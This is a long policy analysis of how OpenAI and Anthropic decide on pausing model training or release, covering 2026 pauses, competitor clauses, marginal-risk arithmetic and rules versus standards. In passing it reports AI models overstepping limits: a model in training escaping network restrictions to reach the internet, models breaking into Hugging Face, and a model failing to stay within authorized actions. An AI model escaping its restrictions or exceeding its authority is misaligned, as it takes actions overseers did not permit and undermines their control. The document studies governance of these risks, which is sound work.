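| Anthropic delays pre-training by at least six weeks (announced 30 November) | Anthropic, announced by its chief executive | "Costly delays", staff moved from other work | Apparently not |

In their announcements, the companies wrote "we" instead of naming who made the decisions. Their frameworks specify who is supposed to decide, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's leadership followed a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, rejected one, or acted before the group had met.

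The first pause, in August, followed the attack on Hugging Face and the early signs that OpenAI's model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

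OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. It estimated that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion on running models would spend about another $200 million on monitoring them. Even after training resumes, OpenAI can't use that computing power to serve customers or run experiments.

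The framework explains part of this restraint. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 7 August it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required. But the two-week pause covered OpenAI's latest models for release more generally, and the company also paused other research that could run code or reach the internet. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

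On 20 September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions through a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to a summary of its 18 November post by IT Home, a Chinese technology site. In a 30 November statement reported by RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI said it had paused despite losing ground to competitors.

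The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to reconsider whether its safeguards are sufficient when one of them doesn't work as expected. That requirement covers the escape, but a company could meet it with a brief review while training continues. OpenAI chose how much to stop and for how long. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards, so when to end the pause was also a matter of judgment.

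**GPT-6.1 Astra.** Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. In its November post on managing frontier risk, OpenAI presented holding the model back as a way of meeting its safety standards.

The published standard fits two explanations of why OpenAI withheld the model. The decision may have been an ordinary application of the framework, which obliged the company not to release the model if its tendency to exceed its authority left a risk of severe harm that OpenAI had not sufficiently minimized. Or the risk may have been only that the model would delete a customer's files, in which case the framework did not apply and OpenAI withheld the model for other reasons, perhaps including its reputation.

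The timing was commercially bad for OpenAI. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and about a month later thezvi judged that Anthropic clearly had the best product, at least until OpenAI's next models arrived. OpenAI gave up the chance to challenge that lead with GPT-6.1 Astra, though the model might not have overtaken Anthropic's.

Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had then. No incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

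Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Those 100 or so are about 2% of its roughly 5,300 employees, but the work they left probably suffered more than one would expect from that percentage. Anthropic also set up restricted computing clusters to make the model's weights harder to steal.

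Anthropic has not put a figure on the cost of a delay, but its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, allows a rough estimate. If the next model would have raised revenue by 10%, a figure invented for illustration, releasing it six weeks later would cost about $800 million in sales. Losing its position could cost more. Amodei noted that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

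No published rule seems to have required this delay. Anthropic's commitments to hold back depend on what its rivals have built or how well they protect it, and Amodei did not claim those conditions applied. The policy's only provision for other situations is that the company would strongly consider pausing. In this case, it considered pausing and did so.

The delay also came at an awkward time for investors. Anthropic's shares had started trading on 19 November, and its value had reached $2 trillion on the first day before settling at around $1.3 trillion. AI stocks were falling generally, so the drop doesn't show how investors viewed the delay. But an executive who cared only about the share price would probably have announced the delay at a better time.

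### Restraint without a rule

These decisions are evidence that the people in charge will sometimes give up money for safety. They also show an advantage of discretion, since a company that did only what its framework required might have carried on in both cases. In September, the problem was a model escaping its restrictions, which a rule based only on its hacking skills might have missed. Anthropic's delay concerned a model that it had not started to train, so there was nothing to test against a threshold.

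However, outsiders mostly see the cases where a company held back, because executives rarely announce that they considered a delay and decided against it. If OpenAI and Anthropic chose caution in four serious conflicts in 2026, their judgment would look very good if they had faced five such conflicts and much worse if they had faced 40. Anthropic's Risk Reports could fill some of this gap, because they have to revisit certain decisions, made since the last report, to use new models internally. They do not have to list every delay the company considered and rejected.

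Safety and commercial interests also conflicted less than usual in these cases. After OpenAI's models had broken into another company, another attack could have brought lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers, so pausing would also have served OpenAI's own interests. Anthropic's delay didn't follow an incident of this kind, which makes it stronger evidence of a company putting safety ahead of commercial goals. But Anthropic acted less than three weeks after announcing that it had met its threshold for automated research, while critics were publicly accusing it of racing toward self-improvement. It also had ample cash. Neither company has shown what it would do if addressing an uncertain risk that had drawn little attention meant giving up revenue it needed to pay its bills.

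A rule would matter most in that situation, partly because colleagues who want to launch would have to explain why the company should break its own policy. Without a rule, a safety officer who wants to delay the launch has to persuade them that the risk outweighs the money at stake, which is usually much easier to estimate than the risk.

The companies' leaders don't treat their own restraint as sufficient either. OpenAI said one purpose of the common safety thresholds it proposed on 30 November was to keep cautious companies from suffering commercially. In his essay of the same day, Amodei proposed letting regulators block the training or release of models that pose unacceptable risks. Both would like their competitors to face the same limits, so the proposals are partly self-interested. Still, executives who believed their own discretion was enough would have little reason to ask for a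 regulator that could overrule them.

OpenAI already has a conflict rule for a much smaller decision. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule specifies who decides, how long they have, and what happens if they remain unsure. False alarms will sometimes interrupt valuable research, which OpenAI evidently accepts.

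OpenAI can estimate that price because alarms are frequent and most interruptions are short. A decision to postpone a major model is rare and may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so such a fixed deadline would be too crude. The companies could still set defaults. Anthropic could require that a model be postponed whenever the chief executive and the RSO disagree about whether it is safe to proceed, and OpenAI could require its leadership to publish its reasons whenever it releases a model against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group.

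## What may a developer do when a rival does not hold back?

A developer that delays a model usually can't make its rivals delay theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written competitor clauses, which make their safeguards or pauses depend on what other companies do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival is careless. Anthropic once had a similar exception. Since February 2026, it has instead made more modest commitments and promised to do more if its rivals are careful or far behind.

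Williams and Freund quote both of Anthropic's earlier exceptions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by GovAI. The table lists them beside the current clauses.

| Clause | Starting point | What changes it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions |
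| Anthropic, 2024 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, while pressing the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, under several conditions |
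| Anthropic, 2026 | Existing safeguards, with stronger ones recommended to the whole industry | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close rivals are careful | Anthropic must delay as needed to reach a higher standard |

### When OpenAI may relax its safeguards

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may change the safeguards it requires for a type of capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival's unprotected model has raised the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI reasons that such a model could limit how much its own safeguards reduce that risk. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

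Suppose a rival releases a model that can guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent, and hired testers get past its filters in 90% of attempts, compared with 1% for OpenAI's. If OpenAI loosened its filters until half of the attempts succeeded, it would still be more protective than the rival. Whether the change increased the overall risk would depend on which model would-be attackers use. It would make little difference if they would all use the rival's model anyway, but it could make a large difference if OpenAI's model is better at chemistry or has far more users.

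OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, so it can't become the least careful developer, but it can come close. The minimum it must meet falls whenever the rival's safeguards get worse. If several companies adopted the same clause, all of them could lower their safeguards to just above the level of the most careless one. Only the condition about overall risk would stop them, and OpenAI does not define a "meaningful" increase in that risk.

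OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from rivals' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the conditions for a formal adjustment do not apply to this judgment. If another developer's careless release made the group more willing to accept a given set of safeguards as sufficient, OpenAI would have relaxed its standard in practice without having to announce it.

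Fortune reported in April 2025 that the clause had drawn criticism. In its announcement that month, OpenAI described the clause as a response to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework also covers a rival that only develops one. This wider exception may matter little in practice, because OpenAI would find it hard to confirm anything rigorously about a model that another company has not released.

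### How Anthropic's promise to pause ended

From September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The original exception was limited to a case where a "clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI would help to prevent it.

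The exception in the second version, from October 2024, covered ordinary competition. It required only that a rival be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, even if the rival was neither malicious nor close to causing a disaster. So the promise had already become much weaker 16 months before the rewrite that made headlines. Anthropic's changelog for October 2024 doesn't list the wider exception among the update's most notable changes, and it describes the update as maintaining the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

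In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. It committed to keeping its existing safeguards whatever its rivals did, but turned more demanding measures, such as security against state-backed thieves, into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could lower if rivals were careless, and now starts with looser ones that it raises if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

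They also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments that don't depend on anyone else. In April 2026 the company added that it might consider pausing in situations its competitor clauses do not cover, and it described the changes it made that month as mostly clarifications.

### The three scenarios

The current clauses are in an appendix to the policy, which Anthropic calls "necessarily high-level and limited".

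| Scenario | What Anthropic needs to know | What it commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will "soon" have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay as needed to do so |
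| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is "strong evidence" that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic defines none of the words in quotation marks, and the length of any delay depends on what they mean. Suppose the company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and needs eight months to make its new model safe. If "significant" means a lead of more than two months, Anthropic would wait four months and could then go ahead with half of the safety work unfinished. If it means a lead of more than five months, Anthropic would wait only one month.

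Starting a delay also requires stronger evidence than ending one. The commitment applies only once Anthropic has clear evidence of its lead, but it ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes the lead is significant. A rumor of a rival's breakthrough might be enough to end a delay, but a rumor that the rival was struggling would not be enough to start one.

The meaning of "soon" may determine whether the first scenario ever applies. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so unless "soon" means within weeks, a competitor will almost always be about to catch up.

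The second scenario has the opposite problem, because it requires evidence about every close competitor. If three rivals have excellent safeguards and a fourth has none, Anthropic does not have to match the three. The same is true if the fourth has excellent safeguards but keeps them secret.

Both scenarios also apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new pandemic virus, but was of little use to AI researchers, would not qualify. Even if Anthropic were two years ahead of everyone else with such a model, it would have no commitment under this appendix to delay it.

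The scenario about a better safeguard has no such limit, so it is the most likely to matter day to day. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI wrote that the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet access, and that teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment. If those tests are significantly better than what Anthropic does, and Anthropic could run them at a similar cost, it has to make a serious effort to match them. But someone would first have to compare the two companies' safeguards, and most of the details are private.

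### How much one developer adds

When a developer justifies a model by pointing out that rivals' models already pose similar risks, it is arguing from marginal risk. An invented example shows what this can hide. Five developers each release a model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

> with all five models: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%
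>
> with only four: 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

Each of the five developers can therefore correctly say that its own model adds only about 1.8 percentage points to a risk that would be 7.8% without it. If regulators allowed any model that added less than two points, they would approve all five and accept a total risk of nearly 10%. If they instead required every developer to cut its own risk to 1%, the total would fall to about 4.9%.

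The risk added by the fifth model also shrinks as the other models become more dangerous. If each of the other four had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk without the fifth would be 59%, and a fifth model with the same 2% risk as before would add only 0.8 percentage points. The fifth developer's case for going ahead would look stronger because the world had become more dangerous.

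The example assumes independent risks, which fits a model that might escape its developer's control. Misuse can work differently, because a terrorist needs only one model that will help. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models and none has filters. If only one company adds them, terrorists who are willing to switch models can still get help, so that company can truthfully say that its filters would prevent almost nothing. If all five added filters, they could prevent most attacks. A developer acting alone can therefore reduce the risk of its own model escaping its control, but may achieve little against determined misuse.

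Anthropic's commitments are nearly the reverse. The company keeps its filters against biological and chemical weapons whatever rivals do, but its promises to delay highly capable models, which might pursue goals of their own, depend on what competitors do. Cost is probably part of the reason, since Anthropic can afford the filters but may not be able to afford a long delay.

Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to the risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems. "Unavoidably" is accurate from a single company's point of view, but in the example each developer counts as unavoidable the risks that the other four are choosing to take. The word is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI are not fixed and depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it.

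The policy does limit how Anthropic can use the argument. The company must say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add little to the total. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on the marginal-risk argument to go ahead, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the trust must approve a decision that depends heavily on such an argument. In the five-developer example, these rules would require Anthropic to disclose the 2% as well as the 1.8 points. Readers would not see the 9.6% unless Anthropic also estimated what would happen if every rival reasoned as it did.

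### Would pausing alone make things worse?

Anthropic defends the rewrite by arguing that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

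Rivals would plausibly press on, but it is harder to show that the world would end up less safe than if the careful developer had pressed on too. In the five-developer example, the total risk falls from 9.6% to 7.8% if one developer drops out and the others carry on as before. Its absence would cancel out that gain only if the risk from each of the other four rose by about a quarter, from 2% to 2.5%.

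That could happen if the other developers all relied on the safety research of the company that stopped, or if its customers and best engineers moved to the most reckless competitor. It is much less likely during a short pause. Anthropic moved technical staff to safety work during the delay it announced in November, so it was presumably doing more safety research than before. A company that stopped for three years would have trouble paying for any safety research.

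The pauses of 2026 fit this distinction. OpenAI was still one of the leading developers two months after its September pause. When Anthropic announced its own delay, Scripps News noted that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its most advanced ones. These cases show that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks without losing its place in the industry, but they don't show what would happen to one that stopped for a year.

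The argument also assumes that a company has to be at or near the front to influence the others. thezvi disputes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and relies on market pressure to spread them. As an example, Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them, and says that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This requires Anthropic to be an attractive employer, but not to have the best model. thezvi writes that Amodei admits a company can run this race from second place, and adds that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to race toward it too.

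A pause might also influence rivals and governments directly. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted the collective action the company says is missing. They think a Risk Report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but still justifies deployment would not have the same effect.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy at Anthropic, expects the opposite in today's political climate. He thinks a company that stopped on its own would look alarmist and encourage its competitors, some of which would treat the pause as an opportunity. He also argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. That is a reason to want a lead, but the leader's credibility improves safety only if it makes the offer. Anthropic has at least begun to do so, since Amodei has asked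 for laws that would slow both the company and its competitors.

### The argument over the old promise

Many people had understood Anthropic's promise to pause as unconditional, and some felt misled. One critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Others said people had made career decisions based on it. Critics also objected that a company can't call itself cautious and then justify moving quickly by pointing to incautious rivals, because how cautious it is depends on what it does.

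Karnofsky accepts part of this. He wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment, and says the company bears some responsibility for that. But he says such policies, which he helped devise, were meant to push companies to build safeguards and to give lawmakers something to copy, and that a voluntary pause was never a central aim. Early proposals for them already included exceptions for cases where rivals were careless. He also says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom.

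His main objection to the old promise is practical. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no realistic way to protect a model against the most capable states in that time without stopping development, possibly for years, and he did not think Anthropic should stop alone. Anthropic made a similar point when it announced the rewrite, citing RAND's judgment that the highest of RAND's five security levels is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

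A promise that a company expects to break can also distort its judgment. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could have led to very expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky thinks that staff can be more honest about risk if their findings do not automatically stop the company. This is probably true of the people who write the reports, but executives also have less reason to act on a finding that requires no particular response.

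Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favorably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, and by its own account it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used its exception, which would have tempted it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last option, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

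The temptation in their second option remains, because Anthropic can still justify a dangerous model by arguing that it adds little to the total risk. Anthropic now has to show more of its reasoning when it does, which is an improvement, but it no longer has to explain why it is departing from a promise.

They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own commitments without publishing more in return. They think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level.

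A limited pause would fit on that list. Anthropic could promise to hold back any highly capable model for up to 60 days if it lacked a strong argument that the model was safe, whatever its rivals were doing. Karnofsky's objection to stopping for years would not apply, and the company would know the maximum delay in advance. The promise would not protect the public from a model that takes three years to make safe. But the six-week delay shows that Anthropic can bear a pause of about this length, so outsiders would have good reason to believe the promise.

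### What rivals can see

A promise to be careful if others are careful works only if each company can find out what the others are doing. Suppose Anthropic treated the condition as met once it was 90% sure that all four of its closest rivals had strong safeguards. If it is 95% sure of each one, and its doubts about them are independent, it can be only about 81% sure of all four (0.95⁴), so it would have no duty to match them even though the evidence about each company was good. To reach 90% overall, it would need to be more than 97% sure of each.

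Weak safeguards are also easier to demonstrate than strong ones. Anyone with an account can attack a public chatbot's filters, and one reliable jailbreak shows that they are inadequate. Showing that they are strong takes many failed attacks, and even then a later attack may succeed. Competitors can hardly test the safeguards on models that a company uses only internally, or its protection against theft. OpenAI may relax its safeguards once it has confirmed that a rival's are weak, whereas Anthropic must raise its own only once it has strong evidence that its rivals' are good. For both companies, the evidence that permits less caution is therefore easier to get than the evidence that requires more.

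The two clauses differ in what happens when a developer cannot tell how careful its rivals are. OpenAI's own requirements stay in place if it cannot confirm that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic has no duty to match its rivals if it cannot establish that they are careful. This matters if two companies are each willing to slow down together but cannot check what the other is doing. If both had OpenAI's wording, or Anthropic's from 2024, both would remain bound by their own safeguards. With Anthropic's current wording, neither would have to wait for the other, and both might go ahead even though they would prefer to slow down.

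Published policies do not solve this, because a company may not be doing what its rivals would assume from them. According to Constantin, OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face in July, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months. A competitor relying on either company's published safeguards at the time would have been wrong, though neither company intended to deceive it.

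Outside assessors could help a developer judge a rival's safeguards. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment. METR has also examined confidential data at Anthropic, so it now has some access to both companies. Without passing either company's secrets to the other, METR could publish a short finding on whether each company's safeguards met a standard that both had agreed on beforehand. Anthropic could state in its policy that such a finding counts as strong evidence.

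But the assessors would have to visit every close competitor, because a single refusal would release Anthropic from its duty to match the others. They would also need to know how quickly each company was advancing, because Anthropic's commitments depend on who will "soon" have a highly capable model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action among laboratories with government measures that make monitoring and coordination easier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing its own policy proposals on the speed of AI research.

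Until such arrangements exist, Anthropic could presume that a close rival's safeguards are strong unless it has evidence that they are weak, and publish that evidence before relying on it. Anthropic could then no longer use a rival's secrecy as a reason to be less careful. It would sometimes delay a model because it wrongly presumed that a reckless rival was careful, and would bear the consequences of that mistake itself.

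## Why do developers leave these things open?

Developers and outside analysts give five explanations. Tests of dangerous capabilities may be too immature to support fixed limits, and lists of safeguards may quickly become outdated. One company's caution may not lower the total risk. Precise promises can expose a company to lawsuits and bad publicity, and open wording leaves room for commercial decisions. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but each applies to a different gap. Being unable to measure a capability is a reason to leave its threshold open, but not a reason to leave open whether a customer's deadline can justify a weaker safeguard. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has explained its reasoning at length.

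### Immature tests

Anthropic found its preset capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. When it explained the February 2026 rewrite, it described a "zone of ambiguity" between models that are clearly below a threshold and models that are clearly above it. Its example is biology, where its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

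In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would reach before they imposed serious risk, but late enough to persuade governments to act.

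Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its fixed testing buffer in October 2024. It could not confidently say how large a buffer should be. Under its first policy, it tested models each time their effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, and it kept a sixfold buffer between the test result that triggered an alarm and the threshold itself. A model that narrowly passed one round could grow fourfold before the next and still be short of the threshold by a factor of 1.5. Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's results.

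Uncertainty about how large a buffer should be is a better reason for a large buffer than for none. If the right figure could be anywhere from three to twelve, twelve is the cautious choice. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, recommended a larger buffer two weeks before Anthropic dropped its sixfold one. Kasirzadeh also argued that, until better tests exist, developers should test for longer and bear the burden of proving that a model is safe. But a twelvefold buffer would have required Anthropic to act at half the effective compute that triggered action under the sixfold one, and some of the models held back would have been harmless.

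Immature tests also can't explain why developers leave open questions that no test could answer, such as how many deaths make a catastrophe. Anthropic's first policy, which Kasirzadeh quotes, specified thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model, but the current policy gives no figures. Kasirzadeh had criticized the figures for lacking a rigorous justification and warned that a company could argue for a higher death toll to put its system in a lower risk class. Anthropic could have answered that criticism by justifying the figures.

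A company also has to choose how much risk it will accept. Better tests would only help it find out whether it is within that limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, an early assessment of the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks, recommended that developers state the limit as clearly as they could and update it as research advanced.

### Safeguards that go out of date

A list of required controls can lead developers to put effort in the wrong place. Karnofsky gives the example of Anthropic, which concentrated on a handful of measures to meet its ASL-3 security standard, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems. Those limits make it harder to copy a model's weights, and he considers them a reasonable bet. But he worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats.

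He is also unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks on weapons topics deserved all the attention it received, but he believes Anthropic would not have achieved that resistance without something like its policy. The work involved researchers who built the filters, engineers who made them cheap enough to run, staff who dealt with customers blocked by mistake, and partners who offered the models on other platforms. Many of them had other priorities, and the published goal gave them a shared priority.

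This experience is a reason to leave the choice of safeguards open, but not the results they must achieve. Larkfield's limit of one successful attack in a thousand attempts would still make sense if the company replaced all its filters. In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote its ASL-3 requirements to describe outcomes instead of specific measures. That safeguards go out of date doesn't explain why frameworks so often describe outcomes with words such as "significantly" and "sufficiently".

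Anthropic's preparations for ASL-4 suggest that leaving goals open also causes problems. According to Karnofsky, the earlier work's urgency and focus had gone, and the new goals felt "daunting and abstract". Staff could either try long shots that would probably waste resources or improve security step by step and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He mainly blames goals that were out of reach, but nobody had written most of the ASL-4 standard either, which would have made it hard to plan how to meet it.

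### What one company can achieve alone

The argument that pausing alone would let careless rivals set the pace explains why a company would make its promise conditional, but not why it would leave the condition undefined. A promise to delay "if our lead is more than four months" depends on rivals just as much as a promise to delay "if our lead is significant", and it is much easier to check.

Karnofsky would keep such clauses loose because Anthropic often can't tell how well its rivals protect their models or how capable those models are, especially while they are still in training or in use only inside a company. A rigid clause could therefore commit Anthropic to something very costly that nobody thought was a good idea. He describes the current clauses as a way of signaling intentions and thinks that, as written, they have little upside or downside. That leaves them with little role in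 a hard decision. Uncertainty about rivals also doesn't explain gaps in a company's internal procedures, such as what happens when Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer disagree.

### The price of a precise promise

Karnofsky thought of Anthropic's first policy as a draft that the company would improve, and was frustrated when people treated it as a "sacred cow". He writes that if he had expected this, he would have pushed for a "very different (and far less ambitious) initial design". His account is unusually direct evidence that fear of criticism affects what developers promise.

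Anthropic drew criticism for withdrawing its promise to pause, which a company that had never made such a promise would have avoided. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI developers, who wrote after Anthropic revised the policy that he would "probably feel pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in it.

There is less evidence that developers leave these things open out of legal caution. Anthropic leaves statutory definitions of catastrophic risk to separate documents, and says it does this to keep its policy focused. The choice would also make sense if the company didn't want a court to read the policy as a legal commitment, and state laws give developers some reason to worry about liability.

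Vague promises can also damage a company's reputation. A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He wrote that Anthropic should have presented the policy as an internal document published for transparency. Karnofsky disputes that the company can revise its policy at any time, since he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and it took a year. A slow internal process does restrain a company, but outsiders cannot hold it to that process. Anthropic would probably have faced less anger over the rewrite if it had stated the promise's exceptions prominently. A company worried about its reputation therefore has good reason to promise less, but little reason to word its promises vaguely.

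### Keeping commercial options open

Companies are unlikely to admit that they left a term vague to protect revenue, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. The Federation of American Scientists noted that Anthropic's first policy did not define a "substantial" increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse. The federation warned that, because safeguards are costly, a developer that did not follow the spirit of its policy would have an incentive to exploit the ambiguity.

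Karnofsky felt a similar incentive inside Anthropic. He describes enormous pressure under the old policy to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, because declaring a higher threshold crossed could have been "extremely damaging to the company". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He also says he weighs safety against "business pain", because measures that hurt a company badly and achieve little can provoke a backlash against safety work in general.

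This explanation accounts for the lack of rules for conflicts with commercial goals, which the others mostly do not. Even without mature tests, up-to-date controls or careful rivals, a company can write that a launch date is never a reason to accept a weaker safeguard.

Commercial pressure fits other parts of the record less well. If Anthropic had only wanted the freedom to sell its models, it could have written precise standards that were easy to meet, claimed full compliance and avoided much of the criticism. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 this way, but that doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It had also activated its ASL-3 safeguards without proof that they were necessary. Commercial pressure probably explains how people will be tempted to use an open term better than it explains why the term is open.

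Lack of time can also leave gaps. Anthropic has to arrange an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers models past a very high capability threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. Karnofsky thinks the threshold would ideally be somewhat lower, and says it is this high partly because the team did not have time to refine it.

### Rules and standards

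Lawmakers also have to choose between precise and open wording. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, because the legislature decides in advance how fast is too fast, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more effort to create than standards but less effort to use, both for people who have to work out what they may do and for whoever judges them later. People are also more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires.

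According to Karnofsky, people disagreed about whether Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard required it to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorized access from stealing the model's weights. He thinks that under the easier reading, Anthropic would probably have met the standard without the data limits it had worked so hard on.

Suppose a developer has to choose between a rule and a standard for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. A rule would require it to design and validate a test, while a standard would require it to pay experts to argue about each model.

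| | Cost to write | Cost to apply to each model |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | $3 million | $50,000 |
| Standard | $200,000 | $750,000 |

With four models, the rule and the standard each cost $3.2 million in total. With more than four, the rule is cheaper. A rule therefore suits events that happen often, such as alarms from a monitoring system. A model that might help someone design a pandemic virus may come up only once before the science changes. For one model, the standard costs $950,000 and the rule $3.05 million. If there is also an even chance that the rule's first test turns out to be wrong and Larkfield has to write the rule again, the expected cost of the rule rises to $4.55 million, which is $3.6 million more than the standard.

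This calculation assumes that whoever applies the standard reaches the right answer. Suppose releasing the model would cause an expected $500 million of harm to the public, and delaying it until it is safe would cost Larkfield, and society as a whole, $300 million. An independent judge would order the delay. But Larkfield would bear only, say, $50 million of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. If it considered only its own interests, it would release the model and leave society $200 million worse off, which is more than fifty times what Larkfield saved by choosing the standard.

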